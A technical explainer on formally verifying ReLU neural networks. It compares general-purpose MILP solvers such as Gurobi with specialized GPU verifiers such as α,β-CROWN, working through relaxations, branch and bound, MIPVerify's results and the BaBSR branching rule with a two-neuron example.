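# Why general-purpose MILP solvers lost ground to specialized neural network verifiers

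## The verification problem and the two ways of solving it

Neural network verification is the problem of proving that a trained neural network behaves correctly on every input in a given range. Testing can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. This matters in practice for image classifiers, which are prone to adversarial examples, inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ only slightly from a picture it classifies correctly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that defences that seemed successful when published have often failed against later classes of attack. A proof that covers every input in the range still holds when someone invents a new way to search that range for failures.

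Most of the work concerns networks whose hidden neurons apply the ReLU function, max(0, x). Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can describe such a network exactly. A MILP has a linear objective and linear constraints, and some of its variables may take only whole-number values. Developers have spent decades improving general-purpose MILP solvers, which include the commercial products Gurobi and CPLEX and the open-source SCIP and HiGHS. Around 2018, a leading way to verify a network was to use one of these solvers, and Tjeng and colleagues did so for a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

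*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest. This tool is a specialized verifier, built only to prove or refute properties of neural networks. It runs its own search on a graphics processor (GPU) and uses a MILP formulation only for smaller networks. Its search method, branch and bound, is also used by the general-purpose solvers Gurobi and CPLEX.

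### The task

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a property the output should satisfy. The competition adds a time limit and calls the combination an instance. The input set is usually a box, in which each input coordinate ranges over its own interval. For an image classifier, the box might let every pixel differ by at most ε from its value in a test image. The property would then be that the correct label keeps the highest score, which can be written as one linear inequality for each rival label.

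Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, reduce all such problems to one form. To prove that a weighted sum of the outputs exceeds some number b, they append one more neuron to the network, with those weights and with −b as its constant. The property now holds exactly when this neuron's value is positive. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" become a minimum or a maximum of several such values, and a few extra layers can compute those as well. What remains is a network f with a single output, a box C, and the question whether

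$$f^* = \min_{x \in C} f(x)$$

is positive. If it is negative, the input that attains the minimum is a counterexample.

A verifier needs only the sign of $f^*$. A proven lower bound above zero proves the property, and an input with a negative output disproves it. A complete verifier always reaches one of these two answers given enough time, but it may take very long because the problem is NP-hard, and no known method is fast on every network. The difficulty comes only from the ReLUs. Without them, the task would be a linear program (LP), which solvers handle routinely even at large sizes.

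### A ReLU as a binary variable

Take one hidden neuron with input a and output y = max(0, a), and suppose that somebody has already proved l ≤ a ≤ u for all inputs in the box. These pre-activation bounds sort the neurons. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and y = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and y = 0. Both cases are linear and cost nothing. An unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, may be on or off, and a binary variable z records which. Tjeng and colleagues use the standard big-M encoding:

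$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge a, \qquad y \le u z, \qquad y \le a - l(1 - z), \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}.$$

If z = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then forces a ≤ 0. If z = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ a, which with the second gives y = a, and the first then gives a ≥ 0. The name "big-M" comes from the practice of using one large constant M in place of both −l and u. Several earlier network encodings did this, setting M to the larger of −l and u.

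The LP relaxation lets z take any value between 0 and 1. The variable z appears in only two of the inequalities, and between them they require

$$\frac{y}{u} \;\le\; z \;\le\; \frac{a - l - y}{-l}.$$

A suitable z exists precisely when the left side does not exceed the right side. Multiplying out gives a condition in which z no longer occurs:

$$y \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}.$$

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ a, this describes a triangle in the plane of a and y, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU is the lower two sides of the triangle, while the relaxation admits the whole triangle. Researchers call this the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after an early verifier. It yields the same bound as the relaxed big-M encoding, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*.

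The triangle is tallest at a = 0, where its top side lies −lu/(u − l) above the true value. This error is 1 when l = −2 and u = 2, but about 0.18 when l = −0.2 and u = 2. Better pre-activation bounds therefore shrink the triangles of unstable neurons, and they also leave fewer neurons unstable. This holds for any tool that starts from the relaxation, whether or not it uses an LP solver.

### Branch and bound

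The optimum of the relaxation is at most $f^*$, so if it is positive, the property holds and no search is needed. If it is negative, the property may still hold, because the negative value may come from a point inside a triangle that no real input produces.

Branch and bound deals with this by cases. Bunel and colleagues give the procedure as a loop over a list of subproblems, which at the start holds only the original problem:

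1. Take a subproblem from the list.
2. Split it into two or more that together cover it, for instance one in which a chosen unstable neuron is off (a ≤ 0) and one in which it is on (a ≥ 0).
3. Compute a lower bound and an upper bound on the minimum of f over each part.
4. Discard every part whose lower bound is above zero, and put the others on the list.
5. Stop with a counterexample if an upper bound falls below zero, or with a proof if the list is empty.

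Fixing a neuron replaces its triangle with a straight line, so bounds tend to rise as the search goes deeper. Once a subproblem has no unstable neurons left, the network is linear there and the LP is exact, which makes the search complete. But n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, so a verifier is only practical if most branches end early.

The loop does not specify which subproblem to take next, how to split it, or how to compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues show that several seemingly different methods fit this scheme and differ in how they make these choices. One of them is Reluplex, which comes from automated logical reasoning and repairs violated ReLU constraints one at a time. When the repairs go on for too long, it branches by splitting a neuron into its two phases.

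### An example with two neurons

Let the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over [−1, 1], and let

$$f(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The task is to show that f is positive. The two neurons have inputs s = $x_1 + x_2$ and d = $x_1 - x_2$ and outputs $y_s$ and $y_d$. The property is easy to check by hand. If both neurons are on, their outputs add up to $2x_1$, which is at most 2, and if only one is on, its output is at most 2. So the true minimum of f is 0.5, and the property holds.

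A verifier has to get there by relaxation. Both s and d range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable, and the top sides of their triangles are

$$y_s \le \tfrac{1}{2}s + 1, \qquad y_d \le \tfrac{1}{2}d + 1.$$

Adding these bounds gives $y_s + y_d \le x_1 + 2 \le 3$, so f is at least −0.5. The relaxation attains this value, for example at the corner where $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$, $y_s = 1$ and $y_d = 2$. At that input s is 0 and the real neuron would output 0, so the relaxed value $y_s$ is too high by 1, which is the gap between the ReLU and the top edge of the triangle at that point. The corresponding binary variables are ½ for s and 1 for d. The fractional value shows that the relaxation is inexact at s, so a search would naturally split on s.

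| Node | Neurons fixed | Lower bound from the LP | An input where the LP attains it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | none | −0.5 | (1, −1) | split on s |
| 2 | s off | 0.5 | (1, −1) | discard |
| 3 | s on | −0.5 | (1, 1) | split on d |
| 4 | s on, d off | 0.5 | (1, 1) | discard |
| 5 | s on, d on | 0.5 | (1, 0) | discard |

Turning s off removes one triangle and raises the bound to 0.5. Turning it on does not help, because the optimum moves to the corner (1, 1), where the relaxation gives the correct value of 2 for s but is inexact for d. Two more nodes finish the proof. Recomputing the range of d in node 3 would not have made them unnecessary, since d still ranges from −2 to 2 when s ≥ 0.

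One can also split the input box. Halving the range of $x_1$ and recomputing the pre-activation bounds gives output bounds of about 1.17 on [−1, 0] and −0.17 on [0, 1]. Halving the second piece again gives 0.7 and 0.1, so this search also takes five nodes. The choice between splitting the box and splitting ReLUs hardly matters with two inputs, but it does with the thousands of inputs in an image, and *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives this as the reason to concentrate on splitting ReLUs. Certain additional inequalities, covered in the later section on strong formulations, settle the example without any split.

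### Inside a general-purpose solver

MILP solvers such as Gurobi and SCIP solve an LP at every node of the search tree and run many other procedures around that search. *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* (Rothberg, 2026) divides a run of Gurobi into four successive phases: preprocessing, solving the first LP relaxation, tightening that relaxation in a loop, and searching the tree.

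Preprocessing, or presolve, rewrites the model into a smaller and tighter one with the same optimum. Many of its rules look at a single row. Given the row s = $x_1 + x_2$ and the ranges of $x_1$ and $x_2$, such a rule derives −2 ≤ s ≤ 2 by interval arithmetic. In another of Rothberg's examples, the constraint is x ≤ 10b with b binary, so x must be 0 once b is fixed at 0. The big-M inequality y ≤ uz has the same form, so a general-purpose solver does propagate the consequences of switching a neuron off. It does so with rules that apply to any model and don't use the network's layered structure.

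The LP solver usually uses the simplex method. The points that satisfy all the constraints of an LP form a polyhedron, and if the LP has an optimum, at least one corner attains it. Simplex starts at a corner, follows an edge that improves the objective until it reaches another constraint, and repeats until no edge improves the objective. The solver records each corner by its basis, in effect a list of constraints that hold there with equality, and each step replaces one constraint in the list.

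Branch and bound benefits from a variant called dual simplex, which *Simplex Initialization* (2021) presents as the mirror image of the ordinary method. Dual simplex starts with a basis that passes the optimality test but whose point violates some constraint. Each step repairs one violation while keeping the optimality test satisfied. It ends when no violation is left or when no exchange can repair a violation, in which case the LP has no solution. This suits child nodes in the search tree, because a child differs from its parent by one tightened bound. The parent's optimal point breaks that bound, but its basis still passes the optimality test. *Robustifying networks for flow problems against edge failure* (2025) describes this warm start for an LP with one strengthened inequality. In the example above, the binary variable for s is ½ in the root solution. Node 2 fixes that variable at 0,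 and dual simplex can continue from the root's basis instead of starting again.

After the first LP comes the loop that adds cuts. A cut is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation but no true solution. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* gives a small case with five binary variables and the constraint

$$6x_1 + 5x_2 + 7x_3 + 4x_4 + 5x_5 \le 15.$$

The last three coefficients add up to 16, so the last three variables cannot all be 1, and $x_3 + x_4 + x_5 \le 2$ is a valid cut. It excludes the fractional point where all three equal ¾. The same page describes cutting planes as the most important single contributor to recent progress in integer programming. Gurobi 13.0 has 26 types, according to Rothberg, and spends much effort on them before it starts branching.

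When the solver branches, it must pick a variable with a fractional value. Strong branching tries every candidate with a short LP solve, which gives good choices but usually takes more time than it saves. Solvers therefore keep pseudocosts, which are running averages of how much the bound rose per unit of change in a variable on earlier branches. In the two-neuron example, switching s off moved its binary variable by ½ and raised the bound by 1, so the pseudocost in that direction is 2. Switching it on did not raise the bound, so the pseudocost in that direction is 0. Reliability branching uses strong branching on a variable until it has enough data for a reliable pseudocost. Gurobi's *Solving Mixed Integer Programs in Practice* (2017) reports benchmarks in which reliability branching gained 736% over picking the most fractional variable, while picking at random gained 2%. A solver would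 compute these branching scores in the same way for an airline schedule as for a neural network.

The solver also looks for good feasible solutions, because in ordinary optimization the best solution so far sets the threshold for discarding nodes. Gurobi 13.0 has 52 heuristics for this purpose, most of which fix some of the variables and solve a smaller MILP. On models from the public MIPLIB collection that went on to explore at least ten nodes, Rothberg found that the best solution at the end of the root phase was on average within 1.8% of the best from the full run. Good solutions are the goal in scheduling or routing, but they help verification much less. The threshold is zero from the outset, as Bunel and colleagues observe, and running the network on any input in the box gives a feasible point. Only a counterexample would be useful, and none exists if the property is true.

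SCIP is built in much the same way. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) describe a plug-in interface for branching rules, cuts and heuristics, and a core that by default bounds every subproblem with an LP, using the suite's own simplex code. They measure progress on 349 models from general collections, which is sensible for a general-purpose solver but means that the defaults are not tuned for neural networks.

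### Inside a specialized verifier

A specialized verifier usually begins with an attack. Projected gradient descent, the most common one, starts from an input in the box, moves in the direction that lowers f fastest, pulls the point back whenever it leaves the box, and repeats. On the two-neuron network, it would push $x_1$ up to 1, reach an output of 0.5 and find no violation. This would not prove that the property holds, even though 0.5 is the true minimum. But if a network violates its property, an attack can find a counterexample and finish verification in moments, without any branching.

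If the attack fails, the verifier computes a lower bound over the whole box. Here it parts company with Gurobi, for most such tools avoid the LP solver and use bound propagation. The version in the CROWN family of methods works backwards from the output. Suppose that, for the outputs $y_j$ of some layer, the tool has already shown

$$f(x) \ge \sum_j c_j y_j + k.$$

It now replaces each $y_j$ by a linear function of the neuron's own input $a_j$, chosen so that the inequality stays valid. For a stable neuron the replacement is exact. For an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient, a large $y_j$ makes the right side small, so the safe substitute is the top side of the triangle, $u_j(a_j - l_j)/(u_j - l_j)$. With a positive coefficient, a small $y_j$ makes the right side small, so the safe substitute is a line below the ReLU, $\alpha_j a_j$, with slope $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1. Each $a_j$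 is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, so inserting these sums gives an inequality of the same form one layer further back. At the input layer only a linear function over a box remains. Setting each input to the low end of its interval if its coefficient is positive, and to the high end if it is negative, gives the minimum without a solver.

On the example the whole computation fits in three lines. The outputs $y_s$ and $y_d$ both have coefficient −1, so both take the top side of their triangles:

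$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x) &= 2.5 - y_s - y_d \\
&\ge 2.5 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}s + 1\right) - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}d + 1\right) = 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}d \\
&= 0.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) = 0.5 - x_1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The minimum over the box is −0.5, at $x_1 = 1$, which matches the LP's root bound. Interval arithmetic alone would have given 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The procedure that gave −0.5 can also be applied to each hidden neuron, as if it were the output, to compute the pre-activation bounds l and u used in the triangles.

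The backward pass is not guaranteed to match the LP's bound. The LP keeps both lower sides of every triangle, whereas the backward pass uses a single line, and a poor slope weakens the bound. When the search fixes s as on, the backward pass can replace $y_s$ with s, but it cannot use the fact that s ≥ 0. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), whose introduction uses the same pair of neurons, fixes both weaknesses by optimizing the slopes and adding multipliers for the splits. The toy network needs neither fix, since its four remaining nodes get the linear bounds $1.5 - 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, $2.5 - x_1 - x_2$ and $2.5 - 2x_1$, whose minima of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 match the table.

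The method is attractive because it suits GPUs. A backward pass is a chain of matrix products, much like the computation that trains a network. Subproblems of one search share all their weights and differ only in which neurons are fixed and in the resulting bounds, so a verifier can bound many of them in one batch. *Closing the Loop* (2026) identifies this parallelism across subproblems as what makes efficient GPU implementations possible. General-purpose solvers also process nodes in parallel, but on CPU cores, each solving its own LP.

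Specialized verifiers choose the next neuron to split using scores that exploit the network's structure. Bunel and colleagues' BaBSR rule estimates how far splitting each unstable neuron would raise the bound. It takes about as much computation as a backward pass and needs no history of earlier branches. Verifiers differ in how much of the full method they use. Among the entrants that Ladner and colleagues describe, PyRAT splits the input box on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, runs only the attack and bound propagation, and returns "unknown" if both are inconclusive. NeuralSAT combines its search with clause learning, a technique from logical satisfiability solvers, and uses Gurobi to solve its LPs.

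### The puzzle

Both families run branch and bound on the same problem. Without cuts or presolve, a solver and a verifier that split on s and then on d would visit the same five nodes of the toy network and compute the same bound at each. On real networks, their performance differs widely. Zhang and colleagues put the advantage of verifiers with bound propagation over an off-the-shelf solver at two to three orders of magnitude, especially on large networks. They also found hard instances on which the best verifiers of the time timed out while a general-purpose solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without branching at all.

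The shared algorithm explains neither observation, so the difference must lie in how each tool implements it: which neuron it splits, how fast and how tightly it bounds a subproblem, how good its initial pre-activation bounds are, and whether it has cuts. Bunel and colleagues asked how much efficiency a bespoke solver could gain over a generic one. Their BaBSR suggests one way to approach this question. It chooses the neurons to split by its own rule but still calls a commercial solver for the LP bound of every subproblem, so comparing it with the full solver gives some evidence about branching but much less about the speed of the LP.

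## MIPVerify: verification by a commercial solver

Tjeng and colleagues released their paper on MIPVerify in 2017 and published it at a machine learning conference in 2019. MIPVerify is a Julia program that encodes a network and a test image as a MILP and leaves the search to a solver, which was Gurobi 7.5.2 in their experiments. Four other groups had already used MILP solvers this way, and the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes MIPVerify as a direct extension of an earlier tool, NSVerify. Its main advance was that it computes more about the network before the solver starts.

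### Preparing the model

The big-M encoding needs lower and upper bounds, l and u, on the input to every hidden neuron. MIPVerify can compute them quickly with interval arithmetic, which adds up the extremes of the previous layer's outputs as if those outputs could vary independently. It can also use a slower method that solves two LPs per neuron, maximizing and minimizing the neuron's input over the relaxation of all earlier layers. The LP bounds are tighter because they account for how the earlier neurons depend on one another.

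MIPVerify bounds neurons in stages, a method Tjeng and colleagues call progressive tightening. It starts with interval arithmetic and stops as soon as the bounds determine the neuron's phase, because sharper bounds on a stable neuron would not change the model. Only neurons that interval arithmetic leaves unstable go on to the LPs, and only those still unstable afterwards get a binary variable. When the input region is a box, interval arithmetic is already exact in the first layer, so MIPVerify runs no LPs there.

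MIPVerify uses a single MILP, rather than one per rival label, to check whether the largest rival score can exceed the correct label's score. Encoding this maximum takes one binary variable per candidate. If one label's highest possible score is below another's lowest possible score, the first label can never have the highest score, so MIPVerify also leaves it out.

All these bounds hold for the box around one image. The earlier MILP tools computed bounds that hold for every possible input, which can be reused from image to image but are much looser. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the box is at most a fifth as wide as the full range in each coordinate.

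### What it could verify

Tjeng and colleagues measured adversarial error, the share of test images that some allowed perturbation causes the network to misclassify. They used the standard MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) datasets, on a machine with eight CPU cores and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Where the solver ran out of time on some images, the error is known only as a range.

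Most of the networks were trained with methods meant to make them robust. Adversarial training feeds the network perturbed images found by an attack. Certified training minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. This bound comes from a convex relaxation, either an LP or a semidefinite program (SDP).

| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Adversarial error | Mean time |
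|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified, LP | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 4.38% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | certified, LP | 0.4 | 4,804 | 173 | 48.98% | 5.1 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 4.21–7.21% | 136 s |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified, LP | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 2.73–2.74% | 46 s |
| MNIST, two layers of 200 | adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 9.74% | 3.7 s |
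| MNIST, one layer of 500 | certified, SDP | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 14.36–30.81% | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | certified, LP | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 49.84–50.20% | 22 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | certified, LP | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 77.29–77.60% | 15 s |

The 4.38% figure was the first exact result of its kind for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. The residual network in the last row has several orders of magnitude more ReLUs than any complete verifier had handled on MNIST. But it misclassifies 73% of the test images even without a perturbation, so those images are already counterexamples. Certified training had also made over 98% of its ReLUs provably stable.

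On the small convolutional network with certified training and ε = 0.1, Gurobi settled over 95% of the images without branching. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the tight bounds found before the search.

MIPVerify was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, an earlier complete verifier, at finding the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The networks had only two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so the exact ratio means little. However, differences in hardware alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

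### What loose bounds cost

To find out which preparations mattered, Tjeng and colleagues removed them one at a time on the small convolutional network with certified training, at ε = 0.1:

| Removed | Time for bounds | Time for the MILP | Mean nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| restriction to the box | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
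| separate values for l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3.0% |

Without progressive tightening, MIPVerify uses LPs to bound every neuron from the start. Computing the bounds then takes twice as long without shrinking the search, which confirms that stopping early doesn't make the search larger. Computing bounds once for all possible inputs, instead of for the box, takes 3,593 seconds. This saves some time on each image, but the MILP takes about 700 times as long to solve.

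The two-neuron network from the previous section shows why. Suppose a tool had computed the bounds for inputs in [−2, 2] instead of [−1, 1], and so used l = −4 and u = 4 for both neurons. The top side of each triangle would rise from ½a + 1 to ½a + 2, and the LP bound at the root would fall from −0.5 to −2.5. With the original bounds, fixing s as off gave a bound of 0.5 and finished that branch. With the looser ones, it gives −0.5 because the triangle for d is still too tall, so the solver has to split on d as well. Fixing s as on gives −1.5, so that branch also needs a split on d. The tree grows from five nodes to seven, with a leaf for every combination of the two neurons' states. The relaxation no longer rules out any branch early, and with hundreds of unstable neurons the search becomes too large to finish in practice.

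The last row of the table concerns the single constant M that several earlier tools used for both −l and u. Eliminating z from the relaxed inequalities then gives

$$y \le \frac{a + M}{2}$$

in place of the top side of the triangle. For the earlier example of l = −0.2 and u = 2, the error at a = 0 rises from 0.18 to 1. These errors pass into the LPs for the next layer, whose bounds get looser in turn. More neurons there stay unstable and need LPs of their own, which probably explains part of the jump in the time for the bounds.

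Binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, present the same difficulty as ReLU networks. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, also attribute a large gap between the relaxation and the true optimum to big-M constraints.

None of the four earlier MILP verifiers had public code, so these ablations also served as a substitute for a direct comparison. From them, Tjeng and colleagues expected MIPVerify to be several orders of magnitude faster than the three tools that used a single M, and at least ten times faster than the fourth. That estimate extrapolates from a single, easy network. Still, Gurobi was the solver in every row, and its own presolve did not make up for the poor bounds.

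### Gurobi, Cbc and GLPK

MIPVerify only builds the model, so it can run with different solvers. On the same network at ε = 0.1, MIPVerify with Gurobi took 3.52 seconds per image on average and decided every one. With the open-source solver Cbc, it took 18.92 seconds and could only place the adversarial error between 4.30% and 4.82%, which leaves about 52 of the 10,000 test images undecided. With GLPK, also open source, it averaged 35.78 seconds and timed out on almost 4% of the images, which left the adversarial error between 3.50% and 7.30%.

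Cbc's result was still better than the previous best for this network, which was a range of 4.11% to 5.82%. So a good part of MIPVerify's success came from the encoding and the bounds, which a free solver could also use. But Gurobi hardly had to branch on this network, and the open-source solvers already failed on some images, so they would presumably have fallen further behind on harder networks. The times also include solving the LPs for the bounds, so we can't tell from them whether a solver was slow at LPs or weak at search.

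The exact results therefore depended on closed commercial code, which users need a licence to run and whose internals they cannot adapt to neural networks. MIPVerify's documentation now recommends either Gurobi or the newer open-source solver HiGHS. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) compares the two on the related task of finding the best input to a trained network. HiGHS slows down relative to Gurobi as the networks grow. At 200,000 parameters, it comes close to the time limit on several problems that Gurobi solves well within that limit, probably because of differences in presolve and branching.

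### Why use an off-the-shelf solver

MIPVerify was a defensible choice in 2018. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) used it in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* because it was open source and the fastest verifier they knew of. Two of MIPVerify's three authors were on that team, but the Reluplex comparison supports their claim about its speed.

A team that models its problem as a MILP can use decades of work on simplex, cuts, presolve and branching, as well as later improvements, without writing any of it. MIPVerify accepts any solver supported by JuMP, the Julia modelling language, so a user can install a new release of Gurobi without changing the verifier's code.

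Exact search also finds adversarial examples that attacks can miss. On the small MNIST network with ε = 0.4, a projected gradient descent attack found adversarial examples for 39.2% of the test images, counting those already misclassified. MIPVerify established that the true figure was 49.0%, so the attack overstated the network's robustness by almost ten percentage points. Incomplete verifiers underestimate robustness. On the tiny networks from the Reluplex comparison, the best of them certified less than half of the perturbation size that was actually safe. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that a MILP solver can be stopped early, because it still provides a valid bound if time runs out.

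MIPVerify's model is also easy to adapt to different questions. Finding the smallest perturbation, measured by the largest pixel change or the total change over all pixels, takes only a few more linear constraints. Using Euclidean distance instead requires a quadratic objective, which Gurobi also accepts. The same model can include max-pooling layers, the shortcut connections of residual networks, and any set of perturbed images that is a union of polyhedra. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents BaVerLy, a verifier that extends MIPVerify's encoding to prove robustness for several images together. *FocusBranch* (2026) still calls Gurobi the standard choice for the MILPs its own search falls back on.

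### Where it stopped scaling

The number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of where MIPVerify fails. The results table includes the same small convolutional architecture trained in two ways, both tested at ε = 0.1. The adversarially trained network took almost 40 times as long to verify as the one with certified training, and it had an average of 546 unstable neurons, compared with 121.

Even that adversarially trained network was easier to verify because its training included ℓ1 regularization, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Xiao and colleagues trained the same architecture without the penalty and gave MIPVerify an hour per image. It proved 19 of 100 images robust and left 77 undecided. The network had about 1,500 unstable neurons on average. Adding the penalty cut this to about 500, and MIPVerify then proved 82% of the images robust within 120 seconds each. Setting very small weights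 to zero raised the share to 89%. Finally, they removed neurons that were nearly always on or nearly always off, and trained with a further penalty on unstable neurons. This left about 100 unstable neurons, and MIPVerify proved 94% of the images robust, with a mean solve time of half a second.

So the solver could quickly verify a network of this size if the network had been trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, such training reduced accuracy more. At ε = 8/255, with sparse weights and the rarely switching neurons removed, MIPVerify proved only 7% of the images robust within 120 seconds each and left about a quarter undecided. The penalty on unstable neurons raised the proven share to 20% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 51% to 40%.

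*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) isolates the effect of the training method by holding the architecture fixed at two hidden layers of 100 neurons. It ran MIPVerify's code on MNIST with an hour per problem. After LP-based certified training, the code found the exact adversarial error at every ε up to 0.4. After adversarial training, it could only place the error between 16% and 34% at ε = 0.1. After ordinary training, the range was 20% to 49% at ε = 0.03 and 53% to 94% at ε = 0.05. The method failed to find the exact error in these last two cases even though the network has only 200 hidden neurons and the method had handled a specially trained network 500 times larger.

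Newer software has not removed the limit. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, reran MIPVerify with Gurobi 11 on six fully connected MNIST networks, with ε between 0.015 and 0.019 and 2,000 seconds allowed per image. It timed out on 20 of 100 images for the smallest network, with five layers of 50 neurons, and on 47 for the largest, with nine layers of 200. The specialized verifier β-CROWN, running on a GPU, did worse on five of the six networks, with 42 to 55 timeouts, and better only on the largest, with 41. Xu and colleagues ran β-CROWN with default settings and were promoting their own MILP method, so the comparison is not conclusive about β-CROWN. Still, the results show that a MILP solver with good bounds could compete on small, dense networks.

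In these experiments, serious trouble began at several hundred unstable neurons, though the residual network had almost 2,000 and caused little. The number of unstable neurons does not fully predict running time. Xiao and colleagues saw Gurobi take a long time on some MILPs with few binary variables, and they could not say what made those hard. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) named two main problems with solver-based verification: its running time can grow exponentially with network size, and it typically cannot use GPUs.

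## Branching: custom rules against the solver's defaults

MIPVerify left every branching decision to Gurobi. This hardly mattered on networks where the search ended after one or two nodes, but with several hundred unstable neurons, the choice of splits can determine whether a run finishes in time.

### What a solver's scores measure on a ReLU

The simplest branching score is how fractional a variable is in the LP solution. When that solution lies on the top side of a neuron's triangle, the two inequalities that contain z leave it only one value:

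$$z = \frac{a - l}{u - l}.$$

This is the position of the neuron's input between its bounds, and it does not depend on the neuron's effect on the output. Suppose two neurons both have bounds −2 and 2, input 0 and relaxed output 1, but one enters f with weight −1 and the other with weight −0.01. Both have z = ½, although the relaxation error lowers f by 1 at the first neuron and by only 0.01 at the second. z can also be fractional when there is no relaxation error. If a = y = 1 with the same bounds, the relaxation agrees with the true ReLU, but any z from ½ to 1 satisfies the constraints.

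Pseudocosts record effects on the bound, but they average over earlier branches, and the effect of fixing one ReLU depends on which others the search has already fixed. In the two-neuron network of the first section, fixing either neuron as on does not change the bound if it is the first split, but raises it by 1 if the other neuron is already fixed as on, so an average of the two effects is too high for the first split and too low for the second.

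Strong branching measures the effect of each split directly by solving two LPs per candidate. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues found that a single LP took more than two seconds. Testing 100 candidates in full would therefore take over six minutes to choose one split. A solver can shorten this with warm starts and iteration limits, but *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) calls the method computationally prohibitive for this task. Reliability branching runs the same tests on each variable until it has enough data. The published comparisons run Gurobi as a whole, so they don't show how much each of these weaknesses hurts its performance.

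### The BaBSR score

BaBSR estimates how far each split would raise the bound, starting with one backward pass of bound propagation. It uses Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's variant, in which the line below the ReLU is parallel to the top side of the triangle, so both have slope r = u/(u − l).

Take one unstable neuron. Let c be the coefficient of its output y when the pass reaches it, and let b be the constant in its input a. The neuron then adds two constants to the bound on f. One is rcb, which comes from its own constant. The other is a loss of t, which arises only if c is negative and equals the height of the triangle times the size of the coefficient:

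$$t = \max(0, -c)\,\frac{-lu}{u - l}.$$

Fixing the neuron as off removes both constants. Fixing it as on removes the loss and turns rcb into cb. The constants in the bound therefore change by

$$\Delta_{\text{off}} = t - rcb, \qquad \Delta_{\text{on}} = t + (1 - r)\,cb,$$

and the score is the size of the smaller change:

$$s = \left|\min(\Delta_{\text{off}}, \Delta_{\text{on}})\right|.$$

BaBSR splits the neuron with the largest score, a rough estimate of how much the split will raise the bound. In the two-neuron network, both neurons have c = −1, b = 0 and t = 1, so both score 1. Fixing s as off raises the bound by 1, but fixing it as on leaves the bound unchanged. With s on, the constant in the bound rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as predicted, but the lowest value of the input terms falls from −1 to −2. The score leaves out such changes in earlier layers. Bunel and colleagues accept this because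 they found that the constants usually dominate when the weights in different layers have similar magnitudes. If all scores are close to zero, they consider the rule unreliable and fall back on another choice, such as a random neuron.

### Gurobi's search against BaBSR

For comparison, Bunel and colleagues wrote MIPplanet, which gives Gurobi the whole MILP in the same big-M encoding as MIPVerify. On the larger networks, MIPplanet starts from the same pre-activation bounds as BaBSR, and both use Gurobi for their LPs. This comes close to comparing the two searches, but it does not isolate the branching rule, because BaBSR also recomputes its pre-activation bounds after every split, using methods that need little compute, and MIPplanet also has Gurobi's presolve and cuts.

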